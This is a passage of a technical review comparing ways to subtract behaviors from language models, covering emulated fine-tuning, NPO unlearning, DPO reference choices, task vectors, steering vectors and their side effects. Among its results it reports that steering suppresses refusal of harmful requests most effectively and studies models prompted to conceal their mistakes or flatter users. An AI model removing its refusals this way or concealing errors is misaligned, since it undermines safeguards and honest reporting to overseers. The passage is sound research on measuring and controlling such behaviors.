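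Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, take the log-ratio from one pair of models and apply it to another. They point out that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, because one can define the reward as β times its log-ratio. A high "implicit reward" therefore means that fine-tuning made a reply more likely, not necessarily that people prefer it.

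Their method, emulated fine-tuning, adds a small pair's log-ratio to a large base model's log-probabilities:

70B base + (7B chat − 7B base)

In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favors places over dates but picks the wrong city. The large base model has better factual knowledge but doesn't reliably answer the question. Combining the two models gives the correct city. Across three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from fine-tuning a large model instead of a small one.

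Setting λ too high degrades the model's output. Liu and colleagues trained another PaLM 2 model to rewrite arguments for and against a proposal without adding claims. At λ = 2 it did this well, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. At λ = 10, the chatbot Zephyr still refused to explain how to make a fake credit card, but its words began to run together.

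A larger λ amplifies the reward model's errors along with its correct judgments. If the earlier example had a third, nonsensical answer with a probability of 0.01% under the reference, and the reward model mistakenly scored it 1 point above the good answer, the optimum would give the nonsense a probability of about 0.09% at β = 0.5 and 73% at β = 0.1. Such errors are most likely on unusual replies, because reward models learn from replies that resemble the reference's. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for keeping the model close to the reference.

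Retraining at the smaller β would exploit the same error. The run-together words may also occur because Liu and colleagues' formula has no plausibility constraint to exclude nonsensical tokens, such as "NetMessage" in the contrastive decoding example.

### Unlearning with only bad examples

Gradient ascent wrecked GPT-2 because its push against the toxic comments never weakened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a reference model to weaken it. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is DPO without the preferred reply, so it needs only texts that the model should forget. The loss for a text y is

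(2/β) × log(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β)

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

W = 2π(y)^β / (π(y)^β + π_ref(y)^β)

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference, W shrinks toward zero. For example, if training makes each token of a 50-token text about 37% less likely, the whole text becomes about 10 billion times less likely, and with β = 0.1, W falls to about 0.18. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

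The reference model slows divergence but doesn't stop it. For a simple logistic model with nearly unrelated training examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof mainly explains why NPO should be more stable.

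Their experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat support this. They fine-tuned the model on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each, then tried to make it forget some of those authors. They tested whether its answers differed statistically from those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the target was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a "retain loss", which keeps training the model on the remaining authors, passed the test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent improved briefly and then collapsed.

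Passing this test is fairly weak evidence, since a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference. The effect of the retain loss is more informative. Increasing its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's other abilities, but forgetting got worse again at a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. These results don't show whether further training would bring back the original answers.

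NPO's stability does not require a reference model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes SimNPO, a later variant that drops the reference and uses the text's average log-probability per token instead, and reports that this can be more stable and effective. The push to make the text less likely still fades as its probability falls, but it fades at a fixed level of probability, whereas in NPO the level depends on how likely the text was originally.

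### Removing, updating or replacing the reference

The argument for removing the reference model from DPO is that the finished model generates text without it. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference, but the replies users see depend on the model's own probabilities. SimPO, a widely used alternative, therefore scores each reply by its average log-probability per token and trains the model so that the preferred reply scores higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

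*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem "premature satisfaction". In its example, β is 1 and the reference model gives the rejected reply about 20 times the probability of the preferred reply. Once training has reduced that ratio to 2.7, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, even though the model still gives the rejected reply the higher probability. Without the reference model, the weight would be 0.73. The example exaggerates the problem for typical settings, because at β = 0.1 DPO's weight would still be 0.45. But long replies can have much larger margins, and then the weight can fall sharply even at small β.

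Such pairs are common. In UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, even a reference already trained with SimPO gave the rejected reply a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. In some of them the preferred reply may simply be longer. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, ignores the reference in these cases by replacing Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, and otherwise works like DPO. They compared it with standard DPO, SimPO and TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. The figures are the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged better than its own, adjusted for length:

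| Starting model | DPO (fixed reference) | SimPO (removed) | TR-DPO (updated) | HyPO (sometimes ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

All three changes improved on standard DPO. For Mistral, removing the reference worked better than updating it, but for Llama it worked slightly worse. HyPO led partly because Yuan and colleagues also gave it a stronger reference, a model they had already trained with SimPO. With the ordinary reference, HyPO scored 29.3 and 45.3 on the two Llama models, below both SimPO and TR-DPO. These results are good evidence for choosing a better reference and weaker evidence for ignoring the reference on selected pairs. The scores measure general helpfulness, so they don't show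 which method best removes a particular behavior. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

Updating the reference keeps it relevant as the model improves, but it also lets the model move further from the original. If each round of training reached the optimum, and that optimum became the next reference, n rounds at strength β would equal one round at β/n. In the two-answer example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would reduce the bad answer's probability from 20% to 0.001%, the same as one round at β = 0.1. The model would also exploit errors in the reward model as strongly as it would after that single round.

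Keeping the original reference model helps when it already has the property developers want to preserve. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested the KL penalty at six strengths on a small Qwen model and compared it with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it produced earlier. On the PantryPlan task, the initial model already gave varied answers, with a diversity score of 0.91. The strongest penalty kept diversity at 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% compared with 79.7%). On MathIR, the same penalty also preserved more diversity than replay but cut the share of problems solved from 81.6% to 20.7%, presumably because it kept the model too close to a reference that was poor at the task.

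A more recent reference doesn't necessarily prevent a model from losing useful behaviors either. *ARMOR* (2026) set the reference to the best model so far and found that performance still deteriorated as the model concentrated on a few kinds of solution. The KL penalty discourages replies that are unlikely under the reference, but it doesn't directly penalize the model for no longer giving good replies. Eliminating an answer with a probability of 20% adds only 0.22 to the KL divergence whether the answer is bad or useful, so training can remove unwanted behavior with little penalty but can lose useful behavior just as easily.

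## Are these subtractions the same operation in different places?

Researchers can derive a task vector, a steering vector and an anti-expert from the same fine-tuned copy of a model. Subtracting any of the three has nearly the same effect if the copy differs from the original only slightly and in the same way on every input. If the differences are larger or vary more from input to input, one subtraction may remove a behavior that another leaves in place.

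### Edits that match exactly

A linear layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W and adds a list of biases b, so its output is Wz + b. As Xu and colleagues point out, adding a steering vector v to this output is the same as adding v to b. A developer can therefore make steering permanent by saving the new biases.

Changing a weight matrix by ΔW shifts its output by ΔWz, where z is the matrix's input, so the shift differs from input to input. A program could copy this shift exactly by running both the original and edited models and taking the difference between their activations, but it would still have to run the edited model. Translating a weight change into an activation change is useful only if a simpler shift, ideally a fixed vector, works about as well.

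Some input-dependent shifts can also be converted exactly into weight changes. Removing the component of a layer's output along a unit vector v gives the same result as replacing the layer's weights W with W − vvᵀW and its bias b with b − vvᵀb. *WAQS* (2026) folds a more general shift into the weights, a matrix times the activation plus a constant. These equalities apply to finished models and don't extend to training, where a projection that works on activations can fail on weight gradients.

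Subtracting a steering vector αv at the last layer is equivalent to subtracting αUv from the logits, where U is the matrix that turns activations into logits (ignoring the rescaling that most models apply just before U). This reduction is the same for every text, so a vector that lowers the logit of "idiot" in an insult would lower it equally in the title of Dostoevsky's novel. An anti-expert's predictions depend on the text, so subtracting them could make "idiot" less likely in the insult but not in the title. A vector subtracted at an earlier layer can also affect different texts differently, because later layers combine it with activations that depend on the text.

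### The first-order approximation

*First-Order Steering* derives how closely a shift in activations can match a change in weights. Scale an adapter by a strength s, and let h(x, s) be the resulting activation at some layer for input x. Then

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s × h′(x) + error, where the error is at most ½Ks²

Here h′(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as s moves away from zero, and K measures how fast that rate can change between 0 and s. Halving s halves the main term but cuts the error bound to a quarter. When the error is negligible, the weight change has the same effect as adding the vector s × h′(x) to the activation.

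That vector still depends on the input. Like CAA, the paper removes this dependence by averaging. It averages h′(x) over many user prompts, which discards whatever varies between them. Suppose an adapter makes a model return insults, shifting its activations by 4 along some direction when the user is rude and by 0 when the user is polite. If half the users are rude, the average shift is 2. Subtracting 2 corrects too little for rude users and needlessly alters the replies to polite users.

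The paper also bounds how much the average can discard. The average squared distance between the individual derivatives and their average is at most Q²L²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and Q is the maximum rate at which the derivative changes between activations. A fixed vector can therefore be a good substitute even for an adapter that treats inputs differently, as long as the inputs are similar.

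### Why subtracting does not reverse adding

When s changes sign, the main term changes sign too, but an error proportional to s² does not. Consider a tiny network that multiplies an input of 1 by two weights in turn. The weights start at 0 and 1, and fine-tuning adds 1 to both. If w is the strength of the change, the output is

f(w) = w × (1 + w) = w + w²

Adding the full change (w = 1) gives 2, but subtracting it (w = −1) gives 0 rather than −2. The squared term appears because the change to the first weight passes through the change to the second. Language models have many layers in sequence, with nonlinear steps between them, so their responses to weight changes are curved too.

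For predictions, *First-Order Steering* uses this formula as a target when it trains merged adapters:

log q_s = log p_0 + Σ s_k(log p_k − log p_0)

Here p_0 is a token's probability under the original model, p_k is its probability with adapter k at full strength, and s_k is the strength for that behavior. With one adapter at strength −α, and after the usual rescaling, the formula is the anti-expert rule with the base model also serving as the expert.

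Now let the tiny network's output be the logit of an insult, which is 0 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. Subtracting predictions at strength α lowers it by 2α, however curved the path between the two models is. The table compares this with the other two subtractions:

| Strength | Logit after subtracting weights | After subtracting the first-order shift | After subtracting predictions |
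|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

Subtracting from the weights works best at strength 0.5, does nothing at strength 1, and makes the insult more likely beyond that. At strength 0.1 it nearly matches the first-order shift, but subtracting predictions still has about twice the effect, because the anti-expert's contrast covers the whole path from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and that path gets steeper. All three nearly agree only if the fine-tuning itself is small. If it had added 0.1 to each weight instead of 1, subtracting at strength 1 would give −0.09 for the weights, −0.1 for the first-order shift and −0.11 for predictions.

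Curvature may matter little between two models. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) compared mixing two models' weights with mixing their predictions, as DExperts does, and found almost identical curves for strengths from 0 to 1. Subtraction uses strengths outside that range, and even within it, accuracy doesn't always change in a straight line. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which studied a model that outputs decisions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%. The model halfway along the path was 6.9 points more accurate than a straight line would predict, and going 20% past the fine-tuned model brought no further gain. Some of this curvature may come from measuring accuracy, which can't exceed 100%.

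*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested both adding and subtracting a task's vector in a model that controls a robot. Subtracting the vector cut success on that task to 0% and left a control task at 100%. Adding the same vector also did harm, leaving success on the target task at 50%. A random change of the same size reduced success by only about 25%. Adding a single vector to the base model, however, taught the robot its task, with 95% success. An edit's effect depends on the starting model as well as on whether the vector is added or subtracted.

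### Turning weight changes into steering vectors

*First-Order Steering* trained adapters that made three models overuse analogies, answer in bullet points, or write in archaic and exaggerated language. The researchers either added the adapters to the weights or converted them into fixed vectors and added those at every layer. A classifier judged how often replies showed the intended style, averaged over tests of that style alone and combined with the others. Each cell gives the result for weights, then for vectors:

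| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.8% → 69.8% | 98.5% → 89.2% | 87.0% → 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% → 0.3% | 91.2% → 64.1% | 61.3% → 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 62.3% → 0.3% | 93.2% → 55.9% | 50.0% → 45.0% |

The vectors kept most of the effect in Qwen but almost never produced analogies in the other two models. Analogies may have suffered most because a good analogy depends on the question, whereas bullet points look much the same in any answer. The converted vectors still did better than ordinary steering. With only one layer steered, they produced the intended style 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for CAA. All these tests used full-strength adapters, for which the approximation is least reliable. They also all added a style, so they don't show how well the conversion works for subtraction.

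If a conversion that uses the average change in activations fails, another fixed vector may still work. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied six image generators that reinforcement learning had improved. Adding the average change to the original models' activations recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement, while fixed vectors fitted to reproduce the improved models' outputs recovered between 90% and 96%. For a generator that had learned to render text, the fitted vectors kept 96% of their benefit after their component along the average was removed.

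Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the same is true of language models. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, unmodified Gemma 2 9B scored 50%. A vector from the difference in mean activations raised the score only to 53%, but a trained vector raised it to 97% and weight changes to 100%.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trained one fixed vector per layer on six reasoning and language tasks. Average accuracy was 1.7 points below full fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7 points below for Gemma 3 1B. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of operations on long nested lists. A shift that depended on the activation narrowed that gap to 3.1 points. The researchers trained these vectors directly on the tasks, so the results show how well a fixed vector can perform, but not whether anyone can calculate one from a given weight change.

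Fixed vectors do so well partly because fine-tuning can itself produce something close to one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. An adapter shifted almost every token along the same line, both on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. But the measure ignored sign, so some shifts may have pointed the opposite way, which would make them cancel in an average. Fixed vectors extracted from the adapters worked, though less consistently than the adapters. The researchers also trained vectors from different random starts, and these pointed in quite different directions, so a behavior need not have a single correct vector.

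### Turning steering vectors into weight changes

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, go the other way. They turn a steering vector v into a weight change

ΔW = vqᵀ

For an input z, this adds (q·z)v to the layer's output. The change is always along v, but its size and sign depend on the input. They construct q from the layer's weights so that q·z is positive for the average input. If q·z is negative for an unusual input, subtracting the edit pushes the model toward the behavior instead of away from it.

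To test suppression, they gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B system prompts that encouraged a bad trait, and had another model score the replies from 0 to 100 for that trait. They had chosen each method's settings for inducing the trait, and simply reversed the sign:

| Model and trait | No edit | Steering vector | Converted weight edit | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
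| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 1.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 14.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 0.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 0.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

The converted edits suppressed the traits far more than the steering vectors did, so the conversion evidently changed the operation. Part of the gap arose because the weight edits covered 6 to 17 layers and steering covered only one. But when Perin and colleagues applied both methods at layer 16 of Llama over a range of strengths, the weight edit still gave a better trade-off between controlling the trait and preserving general knowledge.

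They attribute the advantage to encoding the intervention in the weights. That can't be the full explanation, since a steering vector saved as a bias is also part of the weights and has exactly the same effect as steering. The factor q·z seems a more likely cause, because it lets the size of the change vary from token to token. Using the average value of q·z at every token would test this.

There is also more than one way to convert steering vectors into weight changes. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses a different rule. When Perin and colleagues used it to subtract hallucination from Qwen, the trait score afterward was 34.3, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.8% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing.

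How strongly an edit induced a trait was again a poor predictor of how well it suppressed that trait. Without the bad system prompts, adding the steering vector raised Qwen's sycophancy score to 90.5, while adding the task vector raised it only to 60.1. Subtracting the steering vector and subtracting the task vector gave almost the same score. In Llama, the task vector for evil induced the trait more strongly than the converted edit (95.6 against 63.3) but suppressed it less.

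### Choosing where to subtract

For small edits, a developer can choose mainly by cost and convenience. Xu and colleagues found that weight changes, LoRA adapters and steering vectors all produce similar curves in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's preference shifts roughly in proportion to the edit's strength at first, then levels off. To find the right strength, the developer still has to test each method separately, and test positive and negative strengths separately too. Xu and colleagues' formula, which has separate settings for positive and negative strengths, fits the data closely, but with up to nine adjustable numbers it could fit many smooth curves.

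An easy way to check whether an edit is small enough is to measure the behavior at strengths s, 0 and −s. If adding and subtracting have equal and opposite effects, the average of the results at s and −s equals the result at 0. In the tiny network, the average is higher by 0.01 at strength 0.1, which is a tenth of the first-order effect. At strength 1, it is higher by 1, which is as large as the first-order effect. This check should use logits or log-probabilities where possible, because a behavior rate that starts near 0% can rise much further than it can fall.

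A developer can check whether a weight change's effect depends on the input by comparing the shifts it causes on different prompts, including their signs. If the shifts differ widely, a fixed vector is a poor replacement for the weight change, even at low strength. A model that insults only users who insult it first probably needs a correction that also depends on what the user wrote. Subtracting an anti-expert or changing the weights can provide one.

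## What else changes when a behavior is subtracted?

Subtracting a behavior too strongly can make a model's text incoherent, because it pushes the model into states that did not occur in training. Even when the text stays fluent, subtraction can change other behaviors, because the contrast used to isolate the target behavior also captures other differences. Lowering the strength usually prevents incoherence but helps less with off-target changes, because it scales down the whole contrast, including the part that removes the unwanted behavior.

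Both risks apply wherever the subtraction takes place. Perplexity rose after negation and also with an anti-expert, for example, but the most detailed measurements of these risks come from steering.

### From little effect to collapse

As its strength increases, a subtraction typically does little at first, then becomes useful, and then ruins the output. The slow start is partly due to softmax. Suppose a model is choosing between an insult and a civil word, and the insult's logit is 3 higher, giving it a 95% probability. Lowering that logit by 1 reduces the probability only to 88%, but lowering it by 4 reduces it to 27%.

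The damage accelerates. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation for small steering strengths c:

change in the behavior score ≈ c × a

disturbance ≈ ½ × c² × b

The disturbance is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering, averaged over neutral prompts. The number a is the vector's effect on the behavior, and b is how sensitive unrelated predictions are to the vector. Both depend on the vector's direction. Doubling the strength doubles the benefit but quadruples the disturbance. The disturbance is worse in long replies, because every unusual token becomes part of the context for the next one.

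Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found this kind of collapse in Llama-3.3-70B. They used system prompts to make the model dismissive toward distressed users, then added a compassion vector, which amounts to subtracting dismissiveness. At strength 2, a language model's rating of the replies' compassion rose from 25 to 78 out of 100, close to the 81 Llama scored with a compassionate prompt, but MMLU accuracy fell about 7 points from 82.2%. At higher strengths, up to 5, accuracy dropped below the 25% expected from guessing, and replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

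A short test can also miss damage within the useful range. In ten-turn conversations at strength 2, the share of four-word sequences repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn.

### Which answers count

When some replies are incoherent, the reported success rate depends on whether researchers count them. Suppose a model gives 200 abusive replies and 800 civil, coherent ones. After a strong subtraction, 100 replies are abusive, 400 are civil and 500 are gibberish. Abuse has halved from 20% to 10% of all replies, but it is still 20% of the coherent ones. The share of replies that are both civil and coherent has fallen from 80% to 40%.

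Leaving out the gibberish can also make a method look better than it is. If the subtraction turned exactly the 200 abusive replies into gibberish, none of the remaining replies would be abusive, but the model could no longer answer a fifth of its prompts. Reporting all three shares avoids both problems.

This choice changes which method looks best in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026). CAA gave Falcon-7B the lowest toxicity score of any method tested, 0.076 compared with 0.255 for the original model, but raised perplexity from 15.4 to 75.6. The paper's own method, COBRAS, lowered toxicity only to 0.138 but left perplexity at 15.3.

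Truthfulness has a similar problem, since a model can avoid false statements by saying very little. A method called SphericalSteer raised Falcon-7B's share of true answers from 32.1% to 62.9%, the largest increase in the comparison, but the share of informative answers fell from 96.5% to 71.6%. COBRAS scored higher than SphericalSteer on a combined measure of truth and informativeness (40.3% versus 37.7%), even though only 45.5% of its answers were true.

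### What moves along with the behavior

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured off-target changes in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl. They used five steering methods to reduce refusal, hallucination or social bias, then tested the steered models on 18 datasets. The datasets covered those behaviors as well as reasoning, honesty, moral judgment, political views, and social behaviors such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation.

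Suppressing refusal of harmful requests worked best. It is a clear case of subtraction, though few developers would want to do it. Two projection-based methods closed more than half of the gap between the original score and the maximum in Llama and Qwen. No method closed even 20% of the gap for bias, perhaps because the models already did well on those tests.

Siu and colleagues summarize side effects with a measure they call entanglement, which is the square root of the average squared change across off-target datasets. If one of four scores changes by 20 percentage points and the others don't change, entanglement is 10. The measure counts improvements as well as harm. It exceeded 10% for social behaviors and for moral and political judgments in Llama, and was around 5% in the other two models.

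Individual changes were sometimes much larger. Scores for social behaviors worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal made moral judgment worse by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others.

The side effects also differed from model to model. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more willing to agree with toxic statements about social groups but hardly affected Qwen. Two methods with the same target could have opposite side effects in the same model. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from unsupported claims, a vector based on principal components also made it contradict supplied documents less often, while CAA increased these contradictions. A developer therefore has to repeat these tests for each combination of model, method and target.

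Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. The scores were probably this stable partly because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting with a disturbance above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

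Siu and colleagues hypothesize that the side effects occur because the directions for different concepts overlap. Their experiments don't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the examples used to build the vectors were poorly matched.

### How much of the effect belongs to the direction?

The intended change in behavior also needs to be compared with the change that random vectors cause. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until it caused a disturbance of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. Matching the vectors' lengths is not enough, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

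They tested a CAA vector against sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3-14B. It shifted the difference between two answers' logits by 4.23 in the intended direction. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

| Comparison vectors | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the activations' eight main directions of variation | 0 | 7.8% |
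| Sign-randomized vectors | 4 | 25.3% |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. The 26.5% is better understood as a baseline that the real vector should exceed than as an amount to deduct from its effect for generic disruption. If any disturbance of this size added 1.12 whatever its direction, the effects of the vector and its reverse would average 1.12. The reversed vector had an effect of −3.90, so the two average only 0.17.

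The sign-randomized vectors are a stricter control. Each is made by randomly choosing h⁺ − h⁻ or h⁻ − h⁺ for each pair of examples, then averaging the results. This keeps the examples and the calculation but scrambles the labels for which text shows the behavior. Of the 320 sign-randomized vectors, 4 beat the real one, so the real vector narrowly failed the significance test that Luo and colleagues had set in advance (p = 0.016 after correction, against a threshold of 0.01).

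Scrambling the labels turned out to leave much of the original direction in place. All four vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. An extreme case shows why. If every pair differed along exactly the same line, random signs would shorten the average, but it would still lie on that line. Rescaling it would then give back either the original vector or its opposite. Luo and colleagues measure how close a set of examples comes to this case with

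A = (typical length of a pair's difference along the mean direction) / (typical length of the whole difference)

"Typical" means the root mean square. Here A was 0.61, and it predicts how widely the cosines of the sign-randomized vectors spread around zero. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily narrow that spread. Luo and colleagues still count the result as a failure, because high cosines alone don't invalidate the test, but a control that includes near-copies of the vector provides little evidence about whether the vector's labels matter.

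More troubling, poorly aligned vectors also worked well. Those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 has only 9% of its squared length along the real one, so it could easily beat random directions while consisting mostly of something else. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model, so other vectors may behave differently.

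Luo and colleagues also tested whether the vectors made models more factual or merely more argumentative. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong, so a test with only mistaken users would have shown only improvement. But in three of the four cases, steering made the model less accurate when the user was right, which suggests that the model learned to disagree with the user.

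The results differed when people rated short free-text answers. DeepSeek, which had failed on both scores, stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and 3 points more often when the user was right. Qwen barely changed in either case. Neither result alone establishes what the vector does.

### Rotating instead of adding

One remedy for incoherence is to rotate activations instead of adding to them. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out that activations get longer in later layers, so a vector's effect depends on the layer where a developer adds it. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 rotates the activation by 27 degrees, but if the activation has length 100, it rotates by only 3 degrees. Many models rescale activations before each block, so their direction matters more than their length.

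Vu and Nguyen choose a plane that contains the direction for the behavior. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in this plane, the new activation is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ × u

Here u is a vector of length 1 at the chosen angle in the plane. Rotation preserves the activation's length and its component outside the plane. But every activation ends up at the same angle within the plane, so rotation, like projection, erases some information that later layers might use.

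They used this method to turn refusal up and down in six models. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B often produced incoherent text, with stray refusal phrases in other languages. Rotating only the activations that pointed toward refusal kept perplexity much closer to normal, though Qwen 2.5 3B still did worse on benchmarks over a wide range of angles. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the tests could easily have missed a loss of several points in the other models.

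Comparisons between rotation and addition are mixed. In Dalili and colleagues' toxicity tests, Falcon-7B's perplexity was 21.5 with SphericalSteer, which also preserves length, and 75.6 with CAA. But Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was 68.5 with SphericalSteer and 28.2 with CAA, at similar toxicity. COBRAS also preserves the length of activations, and it did worse in Llama 3.1 8B when Dalili and colleagues had it use ordinary addition instead. Rotation probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee fluent text. A developer also still has to search for a good angle, and Vu and Nguyen chose their plane by a rule of thumb that may not suit other behaviors.

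### Steering only when the behavior is present

Fixed steering can badly disrupt text that needs no correction. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. When they gave it the beginning of a fairy tale about an old man and his sons, CAA made it write about creating an instance of a "User" class in a computer program.

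Their method, DSAS, adds a gate:

h′ = h + g(h) × (h_steered − h)

The gate g(h) is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. It sets the steering strength separately for each token and layer. With the gate, the unrelated fairy tale continued normally, even at twice the steering strength. But the gate did not make the steered text coherent. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated CAA model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file."

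For toxicity, they compared methods at settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The figures are average toxicity on prompts designed to provoke it:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

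The gate improved CAA in all three models. CAST, which makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, did better than plain CAA in the Qwen models but much worse in Gemma, so conditional steering doesn't always help. DSAS adds very little computation. Its main drawbacks are that it needs an additional set of neutral examples (32 sentences here) and depends on a classifier that can tell them from unwanted text.

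Herbster and colleagues show what happens when the classifier draws the line in the wrong place. They gave Llama-3.3-70B prompts telling it to conceal its own mistakes, which lowered its honesty rating from 93 to 24. They then compared adding a fixed honesty vector with two methods that act only on tokens whose component along that vector, ρ, is below a threshold m. "Target" steering moves all such tokens to one chosen value. "Mirror" steering changes ρ to

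ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

At α = 1 this reflects the token across the threshold, so with m = 1, a component of −1 becomes 3 and a component of 0.9 becomes 1.1. The correction is larger for tokens that need it more. Herbster and colleagues looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence rating:

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
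| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

All three methods kept the text fairly coherent, but MMLU accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points from 82.2%. Coherent text is therefore weak evidence that a model's other abilities are intact. Target steering reduced accuracy the most, even though it was conditional, because neutral text in Llama often fell on the dishonest side of the threshold. Mirror steering changed those tokens less because they were close to the threshold.

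The drawback of mirror steering was a weaker correction. This was clearer in Qwen3.6-27B, where the fixed vector raised honesty to 80, target steering to 66 and mirror steering to 54. None of the methods measurably slowed Llama down, but they worked well only when they also steered the prompt's tokens. Steering only the reply raised Llama's honesty to no more than 42, so much of the benefit may have come from weakening the dishonest instruction as the model processed it.

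Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering. For refusal, it was as effective as steering without the disturbance filter, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option, though it still left Llama more biased and partly jailbroken. For bias, it did worse than the alternatives because the condition triggered on prompts it shouldn't have.

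COBRAS uses another condition, reducing or switching off steering on prompts that look unlike its training examples. Dalili and colleagues tested a simpler version of this gate on four steering methods in Llama 3.1 8B. It kept accuracy on MMLU and grade-school mathematics close to that of the unsteered model, but lowered the combined truthfulness score by 1.8 to 4.5 points. If the unwanted behavior appears in an unfamiliar setting, the gate may also switch off the correction when it is needed.

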